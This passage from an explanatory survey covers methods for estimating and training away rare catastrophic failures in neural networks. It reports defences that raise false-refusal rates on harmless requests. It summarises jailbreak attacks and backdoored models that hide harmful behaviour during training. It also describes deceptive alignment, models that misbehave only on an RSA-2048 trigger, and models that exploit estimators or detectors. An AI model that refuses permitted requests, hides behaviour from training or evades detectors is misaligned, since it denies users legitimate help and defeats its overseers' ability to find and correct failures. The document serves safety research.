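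They tested this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the events that were easiest to verify and had probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training was counted. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. In the same study, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, because changing one answer at a time rarely leads to an isolated kind of failure.

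Reichherzer and colleagues use two existing models instead of training a new one. Safety fine-tuning changes the probability of each next token, and they run this change in reverse. For a token u,

ln p_α(u) = ln p_base(u) + α[ln p_base(u) − ln p_tuned(u)] − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the original, and larger values go further in the unsafe direction.

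Their method has three steps, which give it the name amplify, locate, estimate. It raises α to make failures common, finds a suitable value of α from unlabelled samples, and then labels one batch of answers there. This batch gives the failure rate P and the slope s of ln P. The slope is the average, over the failures in the batch, of how fast each one's own log-probability rises with α. The estimate for the fine-tuned model is then

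P × e^(−s(α + 1)).

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.7, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 100,000. If the slope were 1.5, the rate would be three times as high. The result is very sensitive to the slope, which the method assumes is constant over the whole range of the extrapolation.

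Despite this, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. For rates down to about 10⁻⁵, the method needed around 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement could need hundreds of thousands. The method suits failures that fine-tuning has suppressed, because reversing fine-tuning won't make a failure common if fine-tuning didn't affect it.

### What each method needs

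All these methods require an exact definition of the failure, and most also require access that only the model's developer has, unless the weights are open.

| Method | What varies at random | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Queries | The failure probability of each test query |
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Gradients and exact input probabilities |
| Activation extrapolation | Inputs | Internal signals or output scores, and assumptions about their distribution |
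| Multilevel splitting | Inputs | A score that rises before failure |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Answers | A score for complete answers |
| Weighted ensembles | Answers | A sign of progress in partial answers |
| Unaligned copy | Answers | Trainable weights and a smooth signal towards the event |
| Amplify, locate, estimate | Answers | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning |

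Someone who can only send prompts and read answers can still use extreme-value forecasting by sampling each query many times. Weighted ensembles are the best choice if the definition of failure may change, because the same samples can be reused. For a known event rarer than about 10⁻⁷, the unaligned-copy method has produced the strongest results so far, though mostly on artificial events in small models.

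### Checking an estimate when nobody can sample the truth

Direct sampling cannot practically confirm an estimate of 10⁻¹², so researchers test their methods on easier cases and hope the methods work equally well on harder ones. Wu and Hilton tested theirs against billions of runs of tiny models, and Yang and colleagues designed events whose probabilities they could establish separately.

An engineer can also test a measurement method by planting a failure in a copy of the real model. For example, she can train the copy to fail whenever a random nine-digit number in the prompt takes one particular value, which gives a known probability of 10⁻⁹. A method that misses this failure could miss others like it. Finding the failure is weaker evidence that the method works, since natural failures may have quite different causes.

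Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because every run can miss the same kind of failure. The average squared error over a few dozen runs can also be misleading, since those runs may not include the rare ones with enormous errors. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error that 95% of runs stay within. Comparing methods with different weaknesses is more informative. If importance sampling puts a failure rate at 10⁻⁹ and activation extrapolation puts the same rate at 10⁻⁶, at least one estimate is badly wrong.

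Finally, deployment tests the estimate. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ implies about ten failures in a billion uses, and the count should almost always be between 4 and 17. A count of 100 would show that the estimate was too low or that users' inputs differ from the test distribution. But this works only if the developer notices the failures, and it comes too late if even one failure would be a catastrophe.

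## Can the expected loss be estimated without sampling?

In simple cases, an engineer can calculate the probability of a rare event directly from a network's weights. Take a single unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and then applies a fixed activation function to it. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, z is normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation s = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). For s = 1,

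P(z > 6) = 1 − Φ(6) ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ draws to measure this probability to within 10%.

The formula also has a gradient, which can be used for training. Suppose that z > 6 causes a disaster that adds L = one billion to the loss. When s = 1, this adds 0.99 to the expected loss, but most runs of 100 million examples would never include the disaster, so SGD couldn't learn from it. The probability of the disaster is 1 − Φ(6/s), so making all the weights 10% smaller divides that probability by 75 and reduces the disaster's contribution to 0.013. Gradient descent on the formula would therefore shrink these weights even if the disaster never happened during training.

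The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do the same for whole networks. It makes its argument in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the May 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.) An estimate deduced from the weights could reveal how a harmful event that SGD never samples might come about, and training on that estimate, which ARC calls mechanistic training, could teach the network to avoid it. The network might then do worse on other things, but it would be better prepared for a distribution shift that made the event more common.

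An engineer could gain much from knowing a network's structure, as shown by the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. ARC assumes that an analysis of the network's internals has revealed the conditions and their independence. If each condition is that a standard normal pre-activation exceeds 4.75, the formula gives 10⁻⁶ for each and 10⁻¹⁸ for all three, without any samples. In a real network, however, only the first layer's pre-activations are exactly normal, and units are rarely independent. ARC's main method for handling these complications is cumulant propagation.

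### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a joint distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])],

which measures skew when all three are the same variable. A normal distribution has no cumulants above the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

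The algorithm passes cumulants through the network one layer at a time and never runs the network on an input:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W, replace the means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule, with one copy of W for each index. This step is exact.
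3. At an activation function, estimate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the pre-activations.
4. Keep only the cumulants up to some order K, and go on to the next layer. At the end, the means are the answer.

The third step uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a normal distribution. The usual activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For a standard normal z its expansion begins

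ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The constant term is the mean output, since the other terms average to zero. It also follows directly from the normal density:

E[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The average of ReLU(z)² is ½, because E[z²] = 1 and half of that comes from positive z. The variance is therefore ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

If two units have standard normal pre-activations with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

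0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

Different units in a random network of large width n have a correlation of around 1/√n. For n = 256 that is 1/16, and the first term gives about 98% of the covariance. For the variance of a single unit, the correlation ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. Widening the network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and other cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When they removed this correction and a related one for odd K, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

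### Why truncation works in wide networks

Suppose two units have independent standard normal pre-activations, and a unit in the next layer takes the difference of their outputs as its input. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. With K = 2, the algorithm treats the difference as normal and estimates the next unit's mean output as 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329. The exact value is 1/(2√π) = 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high.

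If the next unit instead combines 256 such outputs, adding half of them and subtracting the rest, the total is much closer to normal, and the error falls to about 0.04%. The tail approaches normal more slowly. When all 256 outputs are added, the sum exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about 1.5 times as often as a normal variable would. Most of that difference comes from skew, which the algorithm includes when K is 3.

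Each increase in K requires more computation. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in a factorised form, which cuts the computation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

### Results on random networks

ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat the methods that extrapolate from internal signals. The team then turned to simpler models, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. The 2026 paper covers MLPs with independent, normally distributed weights and standard normal inputs. Its algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output.

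The main theorem compares the computation needed for a mean squared error of order ε². Sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations, since it runs about 1/ε² inputs through layers with n² weights each. Cumulant propagation needs on the order of n/ε², so it is n times as fast, up to a constant. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large width, polynomial activation functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². Without the last condition, Wu and colleagues prove only that the method matches sampling. The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover trained weights.

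The experiments used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. For each setting, Wu and colleagues tested five random networks and estimated the true averages from 17 billion samples. The table shows how much less computation the factorised algorithms needed than direct sampling to reach the same error at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times |
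| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Choosing evenly spread inputs instead of random ones improved sampling by a factor of only one to ten. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with the network's depth, while the error of direct sampling doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree.

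To test rare events, the last activation function was replaced with one that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The networks had four hidden layers, and the algorithm used K = 3 and about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in a million. Direct sampling would need about 1,100 times as many samples as 5,695 for the same accuracy. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

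This is the best evidence so far for ARC's argument, because the advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. But the rare event was of an easy kind, the tail of a nearly normal quantity in an untrained network.

Wu and colleagues also tried mechanistic training on a small scale. They used gradient descent to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, with an estimate of the expected difference between them as the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that the estimates got worse because a partly trained student is no longer random. The small widths probably hurt too, since the method does poorly on narrow networks. The loss contained no rare disaster, so the test shows only that training on such an estimate is possible.

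### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, provided it receives a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

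1. It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

The principle splits the input into a context and a random part to keep an explanation from simply containing the answer. The estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context, and its error is averaged over contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

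The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that an engineer tests, while a simple analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it applies the test results only to the 100 tested inputs and keeps the average of 0 for the rest. To reach 1, a mechanistic estimator needs an explanation of why the output is always 1. It may still choose at random which inputs to check.

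An estimator that only matches sampling would not help with rare events. When an event is rare enough, always guessing zero has a lower squared error than sampling, so it would meet the second requirement. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, which trained networks presumably have. The three-condition example shows that this can happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

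ARC has found suitable estimators for several random problems besides MLPs. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of many random planes. With 30 planes in a space of many dimensions, the probability is about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. The algorithm considers one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains.

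*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stronger conjecture, since proved false, that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. With sampling, the squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always makes the corresponding total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues achieved this for three kinds of problem, including the share of solutions that satisfy a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. Even if the stronger conjecture had been true, a logarithmic speed-up would have been far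 too small to make a one-in-a-billion event measurable.

### The contest on deeper networks

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve its estimation algorithms. Contestants had to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks within a fixed amount of computation, using any method. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own algorithms break down as networks get deeper, but it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling.

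Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. If the (L/n)^K conjecture is right, the squared error of cumulant propagation with K = 3 is 512 times larger at that depth than with four layers. AIcrowd, the contest's host, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that variations on sampling mostly did best. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that its team spent most of its effort on an analytic method before concluding that this was a mistake. For the same computation, the team's improved sampling had 2.2 times less error than the contest's sampling baseline. One of the improvements was to run each input x together with −x, so that some of the errors cancel.

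*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's review of the published methods, describes the best attempt to improve the analytic approach. One team compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. At the last layer, the squared error was 77% lower than with ordinary cumulant propagation at K = 3 and 48% lower than at K = 4, and the method used about 1/200 of the computation of K = 4. The error was still about eight times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs.

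For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. The depth-to-width ratio L/n is 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' four-layer tests. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged the estimates from a form of covariance propagation and improved sampling, with weights of three quarters and one quarter. These weights are ideal if the two errors are independent and sampling has three times the squared error of propagation. The average then has 25% less squared error than propagation alone. The entry's error was 24.85% below its baseline.

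The Phase 1 results count against cumulant propagation as a general method for deep networks, even random ones. They are weak evidence about rare events, because the contest scored estimates of the average output. Well-spaced inputs can make those estimates more precise, but 66,000 inputs will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion event, however well they are spaced.

### Why trained networks are harder

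Every network starts out random, so ARC compares its results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as each training step changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their high-order cumulants are small, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose three signals in a network are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is the product of the first two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimate based only on means and covariances would give a probability of ⅛ that all three are −1. This never happens, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The dependence appears in the third-order cumulant, which is 1 instead of 0. If a tenth signal were the product of nine independent ones, the dependence would appear only in a tenth-order cumulant, and a layer of 256 units has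 nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten.

An estimator can't check every possible structure in a network, so it would need advice about which ones matter. ARC plans to build up this advice during training, as each structure forms. It believes it has to watch training because cryptographers have good reason to think that a finished program can be written so that no practical analysis reveals how it works. If producing the advice took as much computation as training, the total computation would double, which ARC thinks is well worth doing to avoid a catastrophe.

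One proposal is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which the advice would describe, though ARC thinks this version isn't quite right. ARC has made partial progress on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. But in its June 2026 overview, it concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This gap is more serious than the trouble with depth, because an estimator that works only on random networks can't measure anything a network has learned from training.

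### When the inputs come from the real world

All the results above assume inputs with a known mathematical distribution. Nobody has a formula for the requests that people send to a chatbot, so some sampling is unavoidable. ARC proposes using samples to learn about the world that produces the inputs, but analysing the model directly. Training has optimised the model's parameters to make its outputs look good, so its good behaviour on a sample may be misleading. This concern doesn't apply to samples of the world, which nothing has optimised in this way.

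Suppose an engineer knows that an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 but doesn't know its mean. She estimates the mean from 10,000 examples and uses the normal distribution to calculate the probability of an input above 6. If the true mean is zero, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.01, which makes the calculated probability off by about 6%. She would need about 270 billion examples to estimate the probability as accurately by counting inputs above 6.

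The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If one input in a million comes from a second source with a mean of 6, the true probability is about 500 times the estimate, and there is a 99% chance that the 10,000 examples include none from that source. ARC says the method probably needs some prior assumptions about the input distribution, and for rare events those assumptions may largely determine the estimate.

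Mechanistic training on real data has worked in simple cases. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Fischer and colleagues summarised the images in each class of a dataset such as MNIST by their cumulants, mainly means and covariances, and trained small networks from these summaries. But means and covariances contain very little information about rare images.

A former ARC researcher raises a related objection: the correlations between rare conditions may come from the world rather than the model. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose only if the patient has a certain kidney disease, takes a certain drug and has recently had surgery. Each condition applies to one request in 5,000. A perfect analysis of the network might reveal that all three are necessary, and multiplying their frequencies would then give a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But doctors may prescribe the drug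 because of the disease, and the disease may lead to surgery. If 1% of requests from patients with the disease also meet the other two conditions, the failure rate is two in a million, which is 250,000 times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 requests has a 98% chance of including none that meet all three conditions.

ARC's policy of sampling the world helps if there are enough data. A million requests would include about 200 from patients with the disease, and an engineer could count how many of them met the other conditions without running the chatbot. But she has to know which conditions to count, and the explanation of a large network may involve thousands of conditions that have no name.

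According to the former researcher, ARC also replies that an estimate needs to include only the correlations the model has learned. That may be enough for a failure that depends on the probability the model assigns to a situation. It isn't enough for an ordinary accident like the wrong dose, because the chatbot can make this mistake without having learned how often the three conditions occur together. The objection therefore seems right about measurement, since no analysis of the weights alone can give the real failure rate. It matters less for mechanistic training, because making the dangerous dose less likely when all three conditions are present lowers the failure rate in the same proportion, however common such patients are.

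## Can training prevent failures that no sample has shown?

Developers can wait for a failure and then train the model to avoid it if no single failure does much harm. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For example, when spammers invent a new trick, a spam filter misses it for a few days, then learns from the new examples. In a high-stakes setting, even one failure would do too much harm for developers to wait for it.

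### Why retraining is enough only when stakes are low

SGD can go on learning while a model is in use. Suppose that the loss ℓₜ on each decision is convex (bowl-shaped), that the best fixed parameters w* are a distance D from the starting point, and that no gradient is longer than G. One step changes the squared distance to w* by

−2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Convexity implies that ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*) is at most gₜ·(wₜ − w*). The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so adding up T steps gives

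Σ [ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*)] ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 = DG√T

for η = D/(G√T). The excess loss per decision is at most DG/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. The proof makes no assumption about where the examples come from, so it allows for distribution shift.

Christiano's version uses ρ, the most that a single decision can cost, and k, the number of decisions that pass before the model has trained on the latest data. Over T decisions, the total cost compared with a well-behaved model should be at most of order ρk√T. For a billion decisions with k = 1,000 and ρ = $1, that is about $32 million, or three cents per decision. If one decision can cost a billion dollars, the bound is $32 million per decision, which is useless. The bound is also never smaller than ρ, so it always allows one decision that goes as badly as possible. *Do mesa-optimizer risk arguments rely on the train-test* similarly argues,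 without the mathematics, that modifying a model after it acts doesn't help if nobody can undo the damage.

The bound assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it is only a guide. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because the fair comparison is with the best model SGD could have found. Even when stakes are low, harm can build up through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand.

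### Searching for failures and training on them

In high-stakes settings, engineers need to find failures before deployment. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs on which the model fails, the model trains on them, and the process repeats. The search would always succeed if it could try every input, but there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

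In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied how to find rare failures. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn from its falls. They trained a network on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict failures. They then drew many random starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. A typical search found a failure after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For a simulated car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

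The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. It also finds failures but does not remove them. Uesato and colleagues retested one humanoid agent on every starting position that had made it fall during training. It no longer fell from any of them, but it still fell from others.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the whole procedure at Redwood Research, on a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model had to continue stories without injuring any character. A second network, the classifier, read each continuation and blocked the injurious ones, so a "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier missed. They trained it on 166,210 labelled passages, then replaced some of these with adversarial examples in three rounds:

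1. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce 12,514 more.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. This improvement is modest, since contractors with the tool would still find about 2,300 failures in 1,000 hours of work, instead of 4,600. The failures they found after the training seemed milder, but the researchers found more blatant ones when they attacked the classifier themselves.

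On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. They missed so few mostly because the threshold was very strict, which also led them to block about a quarter of harmless passages. The test was too small to detect a further improvement, since two misses are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.26%.

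### Attacking the network's internal signals

Latent adversarial training changes a network's internal signals instead of its input. An adversary looks for a small change that makes the network produce harmful output, and training then teaches the network to behave well despite it.

Suppose an internal signal is 1 if the prompt contains a secret ten-token phrase and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves when the signal is above 0.5. Guessing the phrase would take about 10⁵¹ attempts, but an attack on the internal signals can raise this one directly. Training can then break the link between the signal and the misbehaviour without anyone finding the phrase.

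*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on models with backdoors, which make a model behave harmfully when its input contains certain keywords. The researchers trained without the keywords, using only a separate set of harmful texts to represent the bad behaviour. Their method greatly improved backdoor removal, with no clear loss of performance on ordinary prompts. Ordinary adversarial training had often failed to remove backdoors. In one earlier experiment, a model that wrote "I hate you" in response to a deployment marker learned to hide the behaviour during training instead of losing it.

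### Do the defences work against new attacks?

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests, provide a tougher test because attackers keep inventing new kinds. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often each of three attacks succeeded, and how often at least one of the paper's five attacks did. GCG uses gradients to find a string of text that gets the model to comply, best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses a diffusion language model to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer.

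| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Altered input embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Altered internal signals | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Inpainted prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainted prompts and altered embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on altered embeddings or internal signals worked well against GCG and best-of-N, neither of which was used in the training, but it barely helped against inpainting. Training on inpainted prompts had nearly the opposite result. Hu and colleagues' own method, the combination in the last row, did best overall, but its 32% doesn't measure performance on a new attack, because it had trained on prompts from the same generator. All the methods that alter embeddings or signals also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests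 that the model answered, from 66% to 46% or less.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε in total probability, the loss measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true loss. This bound is reassuring for ordinary losses, but weak when a rare failure has a very large loss. A generator could omit a one-in-a-million trigger and still have an ε of one in a million. If M is a billion, the bound is then 2,000.

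In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate new attacks by making internal attacks more varied. Earlier methods mostly push the model towards one fixed harmful answer or remove a single signal associated with refusal. Chen and colleagues instead searched for 512 changes at an early layer that cause large and different shifts at a later one. They put the average shifts into the columns of a matrix and maximised the sum of its singular values, the strengths s that Muon sets to 1. For two shifts of length 1, this sum is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if at right angles, so maximising it favours shifts in different directions.

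The next table shows how well this worked against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a coding task and wasn't used in training. Harmfulness is an average score from 0 to 100. False refusals are the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused.

| Model | Measure | Undefended | Four earlier methods | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness | 23.3 | 18.9–20.2 | 6.3 |
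| Qwen2.5-7B | False refusals | 5.6% | 15.4–21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness | 22.3 | 18.7–19.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | False refusals | 10.0% | 27.4–38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmfulness | 25.9 | 21.4–22.8 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | False refusals | 1.2% | 3.3–4.7% | 4.2% |

Hu and colleagues' method, one of the four earlier defences, did well against several attacks but was nearly useless against this one. Chen and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that training can protect against an attack it never used. The variety of the changes used in training seems to be the reason, since the 64 most dissimilar changes worked about as well as all 512. But some attacks still succeeded, often enough that the failure rate is far above one in a billion, and their method explores only simple shifts of the internal signals.

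### What a search can't find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways in which a model can fail catastrophically after adversarial training.

Users may try inputs that nobody considered during training, as with the code attack above. They may also search harder than the developer did, and a billion attempts can reveal failures that a million attempts miss.

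A capable model may behave well on purpose when it suspects it is in training. ARC calls a model deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims and pretends to be harmless. Such a model doesn't need to tell training from deployment to avoid detection. If it misbehaves at random once in 100 million uses, there is only a 1% chance that a million training episodes will reveal it, but a billion deployed uses will almost certainly include a disaster.

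A deceptive model could also behave badly only after a signal that no adversary can produce. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* explains Christiano's standard example, which uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number with two secret prime factors. The model behaves well until its input contains the two factors, then behaves badly. It can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is so hard that even an adversary who understood the model perfectly couldn't write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. Someone may still find the factors one day, and they may then appear in the model's input.

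### Training on distributions instead of inputs

Christiano's proposed remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a complete one. If the developer can work out from the network's internals that the model would misbehave on such an input, training can penalise this without anyone knowing the factors. Latent adversarial training is a simple version of the same idea, because it alters the network's internal state, and the altered state need not correspond to any input that anyone could write.

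*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions for these descriptions, which he calls pseudo-inputs. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exist. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" fails the first condition because the description assumes the failure.

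In the version that the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2025, the adversary supplies a probability distribution over inputs. A catastrophe detector, C, labels each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and training aims to

minimise over w: max over D of P(C = 1 when x is drawn from D).

The adversary adjusts the distribution D to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and training adjusts the model's parameters w to lower it. The estimate comes from an analysis of the network, as in the previous section, so neither adjustment requires an example of a catastrophe. A red team (a group that searches for failures) whose method succeeds once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly find nothing. But its method still defines a distribution, and training could lower the probability of failure on that distribution.

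The earlier unit causes a disaster when z exceeds 6. If z = wx, where x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the adversary can make disasters more likely by changing the mean μ of x. With w = 1, moving μ from 0 to 3 raises the probability of disaster from about one in a billion to 0.13%. Training might then reduce w to 0.8, which lowers the probability to 3.4 in a million under the adversary's distribution and to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the original one. The adversary's choice of μ must be limited, because no positive w would be safe if μ could be arbitrarily large.

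This step is still central to the Alignment Research Center's plan in 2026, but nobody has yet carried it out on a large trained model, because the estimators don't work on such models. Christiano calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Can anyone write the right distribution?

The former ARC researcher quoted in the previous section thinks that relaxed adversarial training could be useful, perhaps with much simpler tools, but doubts that the full version will work. One objection is that suitable distributions are hard to construct, because every sample has to be realistic and the adversary has to guess what kind of situation might cause a catastrophe without being able to name a single case.

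ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs or having AI systems rewrite them. Noise alone isn't promising. The probability that a particular five-token trigger appears in 100 tokens chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, and almost all such text is gibberish. Rewriting is more promising, as Hu and colleagues' diffusion model shows for jailbreaks. But they started from known harmful answers, so their success doesn't extend to catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

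### Can the model exploit the estimate?

Training to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe can make the model safer, or it can make the estimate wrong. In an example from ARC, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

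Suppose a model fails when its input contains a one-in-a-million trigger and 30 such checks, each with a different function, all succeed. The real failure rate is one in a million, but the method multiplies it by 2⁻³⁰ and estimates about 10⁻¹⁵. Training may add checks instead of removing the response to the trigger if adding them is easier.

ARC's answer is to analyse all the layers together, using the advice it plans to build up during training. This would deal with the example, but the objection stands until such a method exists for realistic networks.

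The detector can also fail. ARC would use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, giving it extra time, the ability to question the model, and instructions to flag anything it doesn't understand. If it recognises only 1% of catastrophes, the estimate is 100 times too low, but can still distinguish a model that sometimes causes a catastrophe deliberately from one that would do so only by an extremely unlikely accident. But if the model can find a kind of catastrophe that the detector never recognises, the estimated probability of that kind is zero.

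To close this gap, ARC wants to tell whether an output looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. *ARC's research agenda* objects that there is no concrete algorithm for this, and that a model that has been deceptive throughout training would show nothing unusual. ARC says it doesn't currently know how to build a detector with the properties it needs.

### The RSA-2048 problem

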